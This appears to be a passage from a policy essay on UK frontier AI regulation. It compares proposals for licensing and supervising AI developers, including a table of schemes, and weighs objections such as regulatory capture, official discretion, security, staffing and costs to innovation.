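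Speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the AI Security Institute, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026). ControlAI, a campaign group, wants licences limited to developers that meet safety requirements.

Making the institute a regulator could discourage developers from lending it models, which they now do voluntarily. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), written while the government was preparing a bill, recommended keeping the institute as a scientific body at arm's length from ministers. It left open whether a separate regulator should work alongside the institute. Having both bodies would suit culture assessment, because the institute could go on testing models while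 the regulator questioned the people who made them. The paper also recommended that the law cover foreign companies whose systems could foreseeably do substantial harm in the UK, while relying on foreign regulators' assurances where possible.

The government has accepted none of these plans. Its response to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), had written in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

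Narayan argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that a technology lawyer thought Narayan was overstating the law. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would not let a safety official ask a developer how it handled a dangerous test result.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, but proposed international principles instead of a bill. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Under the third, independent experts would check how developers manage risk and might work inside the companies. Burnham did not say whether the experts could insist on an interview.

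Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree to the principles at a summit in November 2027, though he accepts that governments may have to introduce safeguards sooner. Agreement will be difficult without the United States. In September President Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. By late November Burnham had adopted Trump's term "guardrails". The government has not set a timetable for a British AI bill.

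| Proposal | What triggers it | What officials could demand or do | Does it reach people and governance? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | Training above a set amount of computing power, for example | Reports, documents, interviews and observed meetings; delay releases or revoke licences | Yes, through interviews and meetings | Research proposal |
| Dedicated continuous supervision | Being one of the few companies at the frontier | The same kinds of access, with a permanent team and frequent data | Yes, including culture | Research proposal |
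| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Spending over $1 billion a year on AI research, for example | Left open, from disclosure to continuous inspection | Governance, yes; interviews left open | Research proposal |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | A system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Code, data, weights and details of training; testing | No | Introduced in 2025; not law |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | The level of risk a system poses | Prior approval, transparency, codes of practice and sanctions | No interview power among those it listed | Government favours existing regulators |
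| Holmes | Developing or using AI in a business | Audits by accredited outsiders | A responsible officer and audits of processes | No government backing |
| Burnham's principles | Still to be negotiated | Incident reports and independent checks | Possibly, through experts inside developers | Aimed at the G20 summit in November 2027 |

### Objections to supervising developers

Wills concedes that supervision has dangers but thinks careful design and good staff can limit them. One danger is capture, in which officials grow too deferential to the companies they oversee. The New York Fed's experience shows this can happen even at a powerful regulator.

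Besides rotating staff, financial and nuclear regulators can make supervisors wait before taking a job with a company they supervised. Waiting periods are poorly suited to AI because only a few companies employ people with the skills to supervise AI developers, and a rule that kept former supervisors out of all of them for years would deter good candidates.

It would work better if one team asked every developer the same question, such as how it handled its last disputed release. An official who had grown fond of one company would find it harder to excuse a poor answer if colleagues could compare it with other developers' answers. This would reduce the risk of regulatory capture but not eliminate it.

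Wide discretion can also lead to arbitrary decisions. Wills replies that officials need flexibility when a technology changes quickly, and that they can begin with informal guidance and act more firmly only if necessary. This is a reason to give supervisors discretion, but it does not protect companies from officials who abuse it. Judgements about culture make abuse easier, because an official can describe a company as complacent without proving that it broke a rule. A government that disliked a developer's public criticism could use such a judgement to delay the developer's next model.

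Lawmakers could address much of this by separating the powers that Wills combines. Officials would have broad authority to ask questions, but would need to give written reasons before delaying a release, and the company could appeal to a court. A supervisor would then have less leverage in everyday dealings, but that seems acceptable because an unjustified question harms a company much less than an unjustified ban.

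Supervisors who hold a developer's secrets would be a target for thieves. Wills calls for strong security, and officials could reduce the risk further by examining model weights at the company's offices instead of taking a copy. They would still have to store their notes and interview records securely.

The security objection is weaker against assessing a developer's culture than against testing its models. To assess culture, a supervisor mostly needs meeting minutes, bonus criteria and conversations with staff. These are much less useful to a foreign spy than the model weights, code and training data that the AI Risk Evaluation Act would let officials collect.

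A shortage of expertise is harder to overcome. Wills hopes that public service and real authority will attract people even though the government cannot match developers' pay. The AI Security Institute's experience suggests that this can work for researchers who want to test models, but a whole supervisory regime would need more people. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing level, five developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors.

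British regulators told the human rights committee in February that statutory powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Fees on developers could provide the money, as fees on banks often do for bank supervision. Regulators could fill some posts with psychologists and experienced bank examiners, who are easier to hire than frontier AI researchers, but these staff would need technical colleagues to tell them when an engineer's explanation made no sense.

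Wills wants supervisors to concentrate on the most serious risks and warns that their duties may expand beyond these. The single regulator proposed by the human rights committee would have to deal with biased hiring tools as well as models that might escape human control, and daily complaints about hiring tools could easily occupy most of its staff.

Opponents also worry about the burden on innovation. In a June debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to balance any AI principles against their duties on growth and innovation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's high spending threshold would exempt start-ups, and the direct cost to large developers would be modest. If 20 supervisors cost $500,000 each per year, a developer paying for all of them would owe $10 million a year, or 1% of the threshold.

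Delay could cost a developer much more than the fees. If officials take a month to consider a release, the developer may lose customers to a rival in another country. Wills also admits that supervised companies may not always know what they have to do to comply. Starting with reports and conversations, as Wills suggests, would keep the early burden low, but it would not help a company waiting for a decision on its launch. A law that let officials delay releases would therefore also need to set a deadline for their decisions.
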